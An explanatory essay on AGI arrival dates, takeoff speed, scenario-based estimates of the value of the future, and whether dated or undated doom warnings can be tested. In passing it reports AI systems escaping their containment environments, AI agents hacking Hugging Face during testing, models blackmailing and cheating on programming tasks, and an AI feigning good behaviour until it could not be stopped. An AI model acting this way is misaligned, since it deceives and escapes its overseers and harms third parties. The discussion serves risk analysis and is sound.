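By contrast, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the "safest quadrant" of the four possible combinations. One reason was that companies might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. The other was compute overhang, which is computing power that already exists and that a new AI method could use at once. If someone discovers how to build human-level AI after decades of chip production, it can immediately run on a vast scale, which wouldn't be possible while chips are scarce.

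*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops this argument. It adds that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang, because chips would pile up until the ban ended. It also argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so people should be willing to give up some time before takeoff to have more during it. But it acknowledges that the extra safety work possible on a longer timeline might matter more than a slow takeoff.

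The two arguments about takeoff are compatible. An early arrival would be evidence that AI is easy to improve, and so that takeoff will be fast. A company that hurries doesn't make AI any easier to improve, but it might cause a slower takeoff by bringing the arrival forward to a time when fewer chips have accumulated. This works only if the company can speed up its research without also speeding up the supply of chips. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company had sought much more computing power than it first planned, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. That considerably weakens the case for hurrying. In the same post, titled "An Alien Mind" according to Fortune (2026), Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

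A better reason to prefer an early arrival is that today's systems may be unusually easy to align, meaning to train so that they want what people want. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values before anyone trains them to act on those values. Teaching human goals to a system that had learned everything by trying to win strategy games would probably be much harder. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the more likely it is to descend from today's systems. Forethought calls this the most convincing reason to think an early arrival makes takeover less likely, but still thinks the overall risk of takeover is probably lower if superintelligence comes later. A system that understands human values may also fail to act on them, and in 2026 some systems that had learned from human writing escaped from the environments meant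 to contain them.

Fewer organisations could build superintelligence in 2027 than in 2045. If it arrived in 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely be first, and many safety researchers already work at or with these companies. A deal between a few companies in one country should be easier to reach than one between rival governments. But if only a few organisations can build superintelligence, one of them could end up with power over everyone else.

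Finally, waiting leaves people exposed to other catastrophes. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, separates state risk, which builds up every year the world stays in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which people run once, when they launch superintelligence. If *h* is the yearly state risk and *p*(*t*) is the risk of a launch after *t* years, then

chance of surviving both = (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *p*(*t*))

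Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the launch by more than the state risk it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth every year, and that a successful launch ends the other dangers. The table shows the total chance of a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk from everything else | Launch now | After 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
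|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | 29% | 46% |

In the top row, an earlier launch is worse for at least the first 29 years. The safest time to launch is after about 14 years in the middle row and after only two in the bottom row. The top row uses the yearly chance of extinction that Nicholas Stern chose, which is close to Forethought's estimates. Forethought puts the risk from other catastrophes two or three percentage points higher if AI comes in 2045 instead of 2027, or between 0.1 and 0.2 points for each extra year. On those figures, a later launch is safer for at least a couple of decades. However, the yearly risk might be higher than usual just before superintelligence, when weaker AI could help people make new diseases, or rival powers might go to war over who gets there first.

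The launch risk in this example falls only because people keep working on safety. If they stopped, waiting would add state risk without lowering launch risk. Even better safety methods might not lower the total risk. Binder found that a selfish actor who wants to survive should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, so a method that made launching somewhat safer could lead such an actor to launch sooner.

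### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's note is about where people who want AI to go well should direct their effort. Its milestone is AI that can do all AI research without human help.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A leading US company of today | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
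| Takeoff | Fast, driven by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The world it arrives in | Much like today's | Has used AI at today's level or better for about a decade | Has long had AI built into its economy |

The note compares what a given effort would achieve in each scenario, setting aside how likely each scenario is. It divides the work into preventing an AI takeover and improving the future that people get if there is no takeover, for example by stopping someone from using AI to stage a coup.

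value of preventing takeover = fall in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

value of improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

So preventing an AI takeover and designing good institutions are each worth more when the other is likely to go well. There is less point in preventing a takeover in 2027 if a dictator would then rule the world forever, and less point in designing good institutions for 2027 if an AI would probably destroy them.

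To compare the futures, the note assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible. It then multiplies the chances of avoiding various ways of missing such a future. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, guessed these chances separately. Each cell below gives Mia's figure and then Will's, and every chance assumes that AI has not taken over and that the rows above went well.

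| Chance of... | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Power going to enough people with good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures to reflect well or to compromise | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
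| All of these | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Mia's figures, and 54% more by Will's. The note rounds this to 30–50%, and gives the 2035 future a 55–90% advantage over the 2045 one. The top of that second range seems to come from an arithmetic error, because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 16%, not the printed 14%. Correcting this reduces Mia's estimate of the advantage from 93% to about 75%.

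Mia's reasoning for the first row shows why the middle date looks safest. If AI comes in 2027, Mia gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup there. Mia gives China a 10% chance of gaining the lead and, if it does, about a 50% chance that a tiny group would rule. Together these make a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power. If AI comes in 2045, Mia thinks a US coup is much less likely, because takeoff would be slower and people would be better prepared, but China's chance of gaining the lead rises to 50%.

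All of these inputs are judgements. Mia describes three of the four rows as "illegible guesses", and Will feels particularly unsure about the last one. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the last two rows, which are the most speculative and cover whose values are good and whether people will reflect on them wisely. If the scenarios differed only in the first two rows, the 2035 future would be just 4% better than the 2027 one on Mia's figures and 6% better on Will's. Will is less than a third as optimistic as Mia about the values of the people in power. Both accept that they might have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had done the exercise on another day.

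The table also leaves out takeover. The note gives reasons why takeover is probably less likely at later dates but doesn't estimate how much less, so it doesn't establish how much more dangerous an early arrival would be. It does show that the date with the lowest risk of takeover isn't necessarily the best date overall.

The advice depends on a person's role. If the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold, because few others will have time to help. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. They should aim at dates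 nearer 2035, which would give them time to fund new organisations and training, and perhaps large numbers of AI researchers under human control. People who work on improving the future after a successful transition should tentatively plan for 2045 or so, since humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover if AI comes late.

But anyone deciding what to do also has to weight each date by its probability. A funder who thinks arrival in 2027 is four times as likely as arrival in 2035 should probably ignore a 30–50% difference in the value of the future. This weighting matters more now than when the note appeared, because several prominent forecasters have since moved much of their probability to 2027.

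### Planning without a date

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends hedging towards an early arrival, which means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for them. He thinks governments hedge too little. People who work full time on AI risk already hedge a lot, and Ord suspects that some of them have gone further and are betting on an early date.

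That would be a mistake partly because the world could be very different by 2035. The US will have held two more presidential elections. Other companies may lead the field with other methods, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made voters furious about AI. A plan that depends on contacts at today's companies could be useless by then, and a law that has no chance today might pass easily.

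It would also mean giving up projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Suppose a project is worthless if AI arrives before it produces results, and the chance of that is *q*. Its expected value is then 1 − *q* times what it would otherwise be, so it is still better than an alternative that produces results immediately if it would otherwise be more than 1 / (1 − *q*) times as valuable.

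With Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, a five-year project needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as the alternative. Someone who has moved to a 75% chance since November needs it to be four times as valuable, and at 90% it needs to be ten times. Ord says that a person's best option is quite often several times better than the next best. So even the new forecasts don't rule out long projects, but they do rule out many that looked sensible in March. (The sum is a little too kind to long projects, because it ignores Ord's point that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable.)

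In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But they want a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. If they get their pause, superintelligence will arrive later than they now predict, and the world will need treaty inspectors, experienced officials and a new generation of safety researchers. So even people who expect superintelligence in 2027 have a reason to want some people working on projects that take years.

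They could also be wrong about 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The article calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier, and reports that even most people who fear AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months. Naam's evidence that AI improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks is another reason not to rule out later dates.

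In November, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a test for plans made under this uncertainty. A plan is bad if it needs more time than it would have if superintelligence arrived in 2027. It is also bad if it assumes that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and has no fallback. A researcher who does nothing about AI risk until finishing a five-year degree fails the first part of the test, and a charity that spends its whole endowment by the end of 2027 fails the second.

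The test is a good one for humanity's efforts as a whole but too strict for each person. The mayor in Ord's volcano example needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts this year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten. The same person needn't organise both, but it would be reckless for everybody in the town to work on only one of them.

Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. If he is right, preparing for it to come early mostly means finding ways to delay it. But Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. It might drive development into secret military projects, or end with a burst of progress as developers put all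 the chips that had piled up to use. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. The lead is only a few months at present, so this wouldn't give people much more time.

### Which claims need a date

People can claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause an irreversible catastrophe without predicting when superintelligence will arrive. But they often also estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and that estimate depends on when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

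Suppose the imaginary forecaster whose median was 2054 thinks AI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives, and then moves most of the probability to earlier dates after reading the news. The figures are invented.

| AI arrives in | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Chance of arrival, old forecast | Chance of arrival, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 2037–2046 | 20% | 25% | 20% |
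| 2047–2056 | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| 2057–2096 | 10% | 35% | 15% |

Multiplying the risk for each arrival date by the chance of arrival then, and adding the results, gives a total risk of about 14% on the old forecast and 22% on the new one. The forecaster hasn't changed any opinion about how dangerous AI would be at a given date, though a reader who saw only the two totals would probably assume they had.

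Estimating the risk *given* that AI arrives doesn't avoid this problem. That figure rises from 15% to 23%, because it is still an average over all the dates when AI might arrive. Only a figure for a particular date, or for a row like those in the table, would stay the same.

The danger depends mainly on how well people have prepared, and the arrival date is only a rough guide to that. Ten years of flourishing safety research would leave the world much safer than ten years in which governments and companies did nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date when they claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they limit the claim to superintelligence built with present methods, so it might not apply if better methods were used.

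Most estimates are less careful. When AI researchers answer a survey by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%, each has to guess how much preparation will come first. Two researchers who both answer 10% might disagree widely about the danger of a superintelligence built in 2030 if one expects it then and the other expects it in 2080.

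## Can a warning without a date be tested, and what happens when named dates pass?

A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is wrong if people are still alive in 2031, but the passing of time can't disprove a prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone whenever somebody builds it. Each safe year shows only that nobody has built it yet, and if the prediction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Critics conclude that such a claim isn't really a forecast and that governments shouldn't act on it.

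In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint at length about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. They want a theory of AI training that makes predictions about systems people can study now, and they agree that demanding to see an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory. By their account, the two didn't foresee language models, or that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always held that their theories were compatible with the new evidence.

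### What the passing years can show

Most people who give the warning also have a timeline, even if they don't think the danger depends on it. Given a timeline, each year that passes without human-level AI is evidence that it will arrive late or never. The imaginary forecaster whose median was 2054 gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2096 or never. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, that 10% should rise to about 11%, because the forecaster had given a 10% chance to arrival in the first decade, which can now be ruled out. If it still hasn't arrived, the figure should be 22% by the end of 2056 and about 63% by the end of 2086.

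So the forecaster's belief can be tested, but only over a lifetime. A forecaster who expects AI sooner gets evidence sooner. Someone who gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2036 and a 5% chance of "after 2096 or never" would have to raise the 5% to 10% if 2036 passed without AI arriving.

All this tests only whether and when superintelligence will come. A century without it would say nothing about how it would behave.

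### Evidence against each premise

The argument for preparing now had four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

A long plateau would count against the first claim, that people can build superintelligence and probably will some day. Suppose companies multiplied their computing power many times over for twenty years and AI still couldn't do work that an ordinary office worker finds easy. That would be strong evidence against present methods but weaker evidence against the claim itself, since somebody might yet invent a better method.

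People have said before that AI progress was levelling off. In an exchange of open letters with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed occasions on which Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at sums like two trophies plus one trophy. A year later he pointed out that AI couldn't work out that somebody who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

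That is a fair criticism of sceptics who complain about failed predictions. It also shows that the first premise could have been refuted, since the plateau might have happened. But a sceptic who was wrong about how capable AI would become may still be right that it won't kill anyone.

The third premise was that methods of control may take a long time to develop. It would fail if, after a few years of effort, researchers produced methods that worked and understood why they worked. The fourth was that superintelligence has a substantial chance of arriving soon enough for present work to matter. No single event can refute a probability, but people can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

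The second premise, that superintelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe, is the difficult one to test. Evidence that control methods keep working as AI becomes more capable would weaken it, as would evidence that people can recover from serious failures and prevent them from recurring. Barnett and colleagues think such evidence is already appearing. They say language models became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without anyone first discovering a grand solution, as OpenAI released models, noticed problems and fixed them.

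In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. People who fear superintelligence can say that control failed. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they expect safety to improve through failures like this one, which people noticed, survived and can now correct. One incident can't show which side is right, but a trend could. If serious failures of control become rarer with each generation of models, even as the models gain more power to cause them, that should reassure people. If they become more frequent or harder to detect, Barnett and colleagues should worry.

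Neither side has been very good at saying in advance what would change its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AI has alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices, so the list supports a theory of human drives instead. But people have done almost every kind of bad thing, so it is hard to imagine any AI behaviour that Barnett and colleagues would have to call alien. The label also matters less than they suggest, because a superintelligence with the drives of a human tyrant would also be dangerous.

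### The last step

Yudkowsky and Soares think the greatest difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, and "after", when it is strong enough to do so. Engineers can test their methods only while the AI is too weak, but the methods have to work on the first try once it is strong enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose there are ten steps from today's AI to superintelligence. One theory is that present methods of control will work at every step, and the other is that they will fail at one of them. Someone starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely. The table gives the probability that this person should assign to the pessimistic theory after each step that AI passes safely.

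| Steps passed safely | If failure was equally likely at each step | If failure can come only at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 9 | 9% | 50% |

Success is reassuring in the middle column, but nine successes in a row in the right-hand column give no reason to favor either theory, because both predict them. An AI with the wrong goals might produce the right-hand pattern, since it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

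Barnett and colleagues object that anyone can explain away good behaviour as pretence. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. However, people trust the co-worker because they have long experience of co-workers sharing food, whereas companies train an AI until it seems friendly, so its seeming friendly is weaker evidence. It is still some evidence, and the possibility that an AI is pretending is not a reason to think that it probably is.

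Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the gap exists. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, yet can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time at that intermediate level, where people can watch it resist control and learn from what it does. If they are right, the middle column is the better guide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

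Researchers can get some evidence about the last step beforehand. They can try to convince a weaker AI that it has already escaped supervision and watch what it does, or look for hidden goals in its internal workings. If they found nothing in one generation of models after another, the figures in the right-hand column should start to fall, though not to zero, because a more capable AI is also better at recognising a test.

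So most of the argument can be tested, but its most important claim is hard to test before it is too late to use the answer. This weakens the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares more than that of AI researchers who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%, because near-certainty requires strong evidence that isn't available yet. A lack of evidence can't justify near-certainty of safety either. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate Shapira published in November 2026, the commentator Prakash Narayanan said that AI may already be smarter than any individual person and that he expected it to begin improving itself within a year. He nevertheless put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", a dated forecast that nobody would be left to correct if it proved wrong. He also said he expected incidents far crazier than the Hugging Face hack and that they wouldn't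 change his mind.

### After GPT-5

The best-known case of a date apparently failing came in August 2025. Sam Altman had said that GPT-5 felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. Users ran into a series of bugs, and OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models, then reversed the decision. GPT-5 set benchmark records, but many people thought it worse than its predecessor in daily use. Afterwards, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI.

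No prominent forecast had failed. *AI 2027*, the obvious target for critics, had come out only four months earlier and put its main events about two years in the future. A disappointing model was a reason to push such forecasts somewhat later, and many people did.

That autumn Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, and MIT Technology Review published a selection in December. According to Obsolete, most of them said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Krishnan and David Sacks "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell replied that the case had never been about imminence. Many of the others, though, thought the changes in timelines were important. Helen Toner thought forecast timelines had shortened so much since ChatGPT that adding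 a year or two hardly affected the need to prepare.

Within months the mood had reversed. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* says short timelines became popular after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in late 2024, fell out of favour in 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion was imminent. It argues that AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout. If so, Krishnan mistook a change of mood for a refutation, and anyone who panicked in early 2026 because the mood had changed back made a similar mistake.

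### The warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". CBS News quotes the physicist Max Tegmark: "What's new is the fact that we're getting so close to being outsmarted."

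In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris went further. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that he saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved, or caught up in the accompanying wars and engineered diseases.

A date makes these warnings only a little easier to test. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also gives a 90% chance of survival. Suppose an onlooker thinks that estimate and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the onlooker should raise the probability that the sceptic is right from 50% to 53%. If Shlegeris's year passes normally, that probability should rise to 56%. Only a long run of such warnings, all wrong, would discredit the people who gave them.

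### Do the dates shift to suit the argument?

A critic could say that people who warn about superintelligent AI use urgency when it persuades and drop it when the dates slip. Some of them said when AI seemed to stall that it had never mattered how soon superintelligence would arrive, but the public heard that AI might kill everyone by 2030 when progress sped up.

This is wrong about where the undated argument came from. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that his case didn't depend on an imminent breakthrough, and Russell wasn't making excuses for GPT-5 when he gave the example of an asteroid due in 2067. Russell and Coxon are also different people and needn't agree. And someone can consistently believe that AI would be dangerous whenever it came and that a nearer date makes preparation more urgent.

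It is inconsistent to treat a nearer date as a reason for more urgency but not a later date as a reason for less. Ladish, who was relieved to have more time, is consistent. So is the AI Futures Project, which published later dates in December 2025 as openly as it published earlier ones in 2026. Toner is also consistent, because she named a limit, 30 years, within which she thinks many people should be working on the problem.

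Still, the temptation to lead with a date is strong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball observes that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, and wonders why Coxon's posts made such an impact when others had given the warning for years. He suspects the reason is growing unease about AI. The dramatic resignation must have helped, and perhaps the phrase "by the end of the decade" did too.

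*AI 2027* is harder to defend, because its authors put their most likely year in the title. Pinker (2026), replying to Alexander in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that 2027 was then about six weeks away. He does mention that the authors' medians were later. But in the passage he quotes, AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030, so nobody can say at the start of 2028 that the scenario's ending has failed to happen. Pinker adds that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates, which makes that estimate almost impossible to score.

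The charge fits AI companies better. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that their leaders present AGI as near when they want investment and light regulation, and as decades away when somebody might hold them to a promise. In 2024, for example, Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. A few thousand days can mean anything from about five years to more than twenty. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites a more precise prediction from 2011, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which people will soon be able to check.

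### Agreeing on a date beforehand

Making people commit to dates in advance would stop them from moving those dates whenever they liked. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined a public debate with an audience vote and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. That is sensible, but a pessimist who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, so the bets have to be on earlier events, such as whether AI can do a researcher's job by a certain year.

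*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a whole community stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the world in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". Its author thinks there is a real problem but compares the talk about it to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The author expects people in 2028 to say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI is still just around the corner. Constant alarm makes sense in a burning house, the author argues, but it only exhausts people if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades.

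The post also recalls earlier scares. The author's parents grew up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the new century. Such failures are a reason for some doubt about any new prophecy. (They can't include a correct warning of human extinction, since nobody would be around to put it on the list.)

The first reply to the post objected that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so they expected a quiet 2027. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, which argues for broad timelines, supports a similar view. Someone who names a single year risks losing all credibility when it passes, even if the danger is real. Ord's very wide range avoids this risk, but it also means that for a long time almost nothing can show his forecast to be wrong.

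The forecasts of November 2026 make 2028 a much better test than it was when the post appeared. Suppose an onlooker is undecided between a sceptic, who gives a 5% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by January 2028, and a forecaster, who gives 20%. If none exists by then, the onlooker's confidence in the sceptic rises from 50% to 54%. If the forecaster had given 60%, it would rise to 70%. Lifland and colleagues now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, so they have put their reputation for forecasting at real risk.

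A deliberate slowdown could spoil the test, because their forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose. According to the LessWrong post, if *AI 2027* didn't come true, people could say that its own popularity had changed the outcome. Forecasters could reduce this problem by saying now which laws or agreements would count as a slowdown and how much delay each should cause. The test could also fail because "basically like it does today" is vague. AI agents have already hacked a company while OpenAI was testing them, which makes it hard to describe the world as basically like that of mid-2025.

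### Can the warnings themselves do harm?

Gary Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and says even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time to prepare. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written in early 2026, he blames people who said AGI was near for speeding up the race they wanted to slow. He argues that their claims that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology. He links this to a dispute in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to let the US government use the company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus also fears that after so many false alarms, nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

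It is hard to know how much of the race the warnings caused. Companies could see that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use ChatGPT, and governments worry about falling behind in most technologies. But there is at least some evidence that warnings can backfire. The LessWrong post, by a member of that community since 2011, says one of its organisations may have had its greatest effect on AI by inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. Marcus's point about false alarms holds only if the alarms are false. In 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and that period isn't over yet.

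A more common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) traces this complaint to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint returned after Coxon's resignation, when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard found it suspicious that they did so just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has imposed the story of dangerous superintelligence on the public, and that critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

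Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans beforehand so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers.

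People were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. If the headlines had strongly distracted people from those harms, a study with so many participants would probably have shown it.

The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading some headlines, but Lennard's complaint is mainly about what powerful people do. A senator who spends a month on a bill about superintelligence has a month less for a bill about data centres, however worried voters are about both. A survey can't settle whether attention to superintelligence displaces other work in this way. Lennard's own account gives some reason to doubt it, though, since she describes opposition to data centres and classroom AI growing while the executives were talking about extinction.
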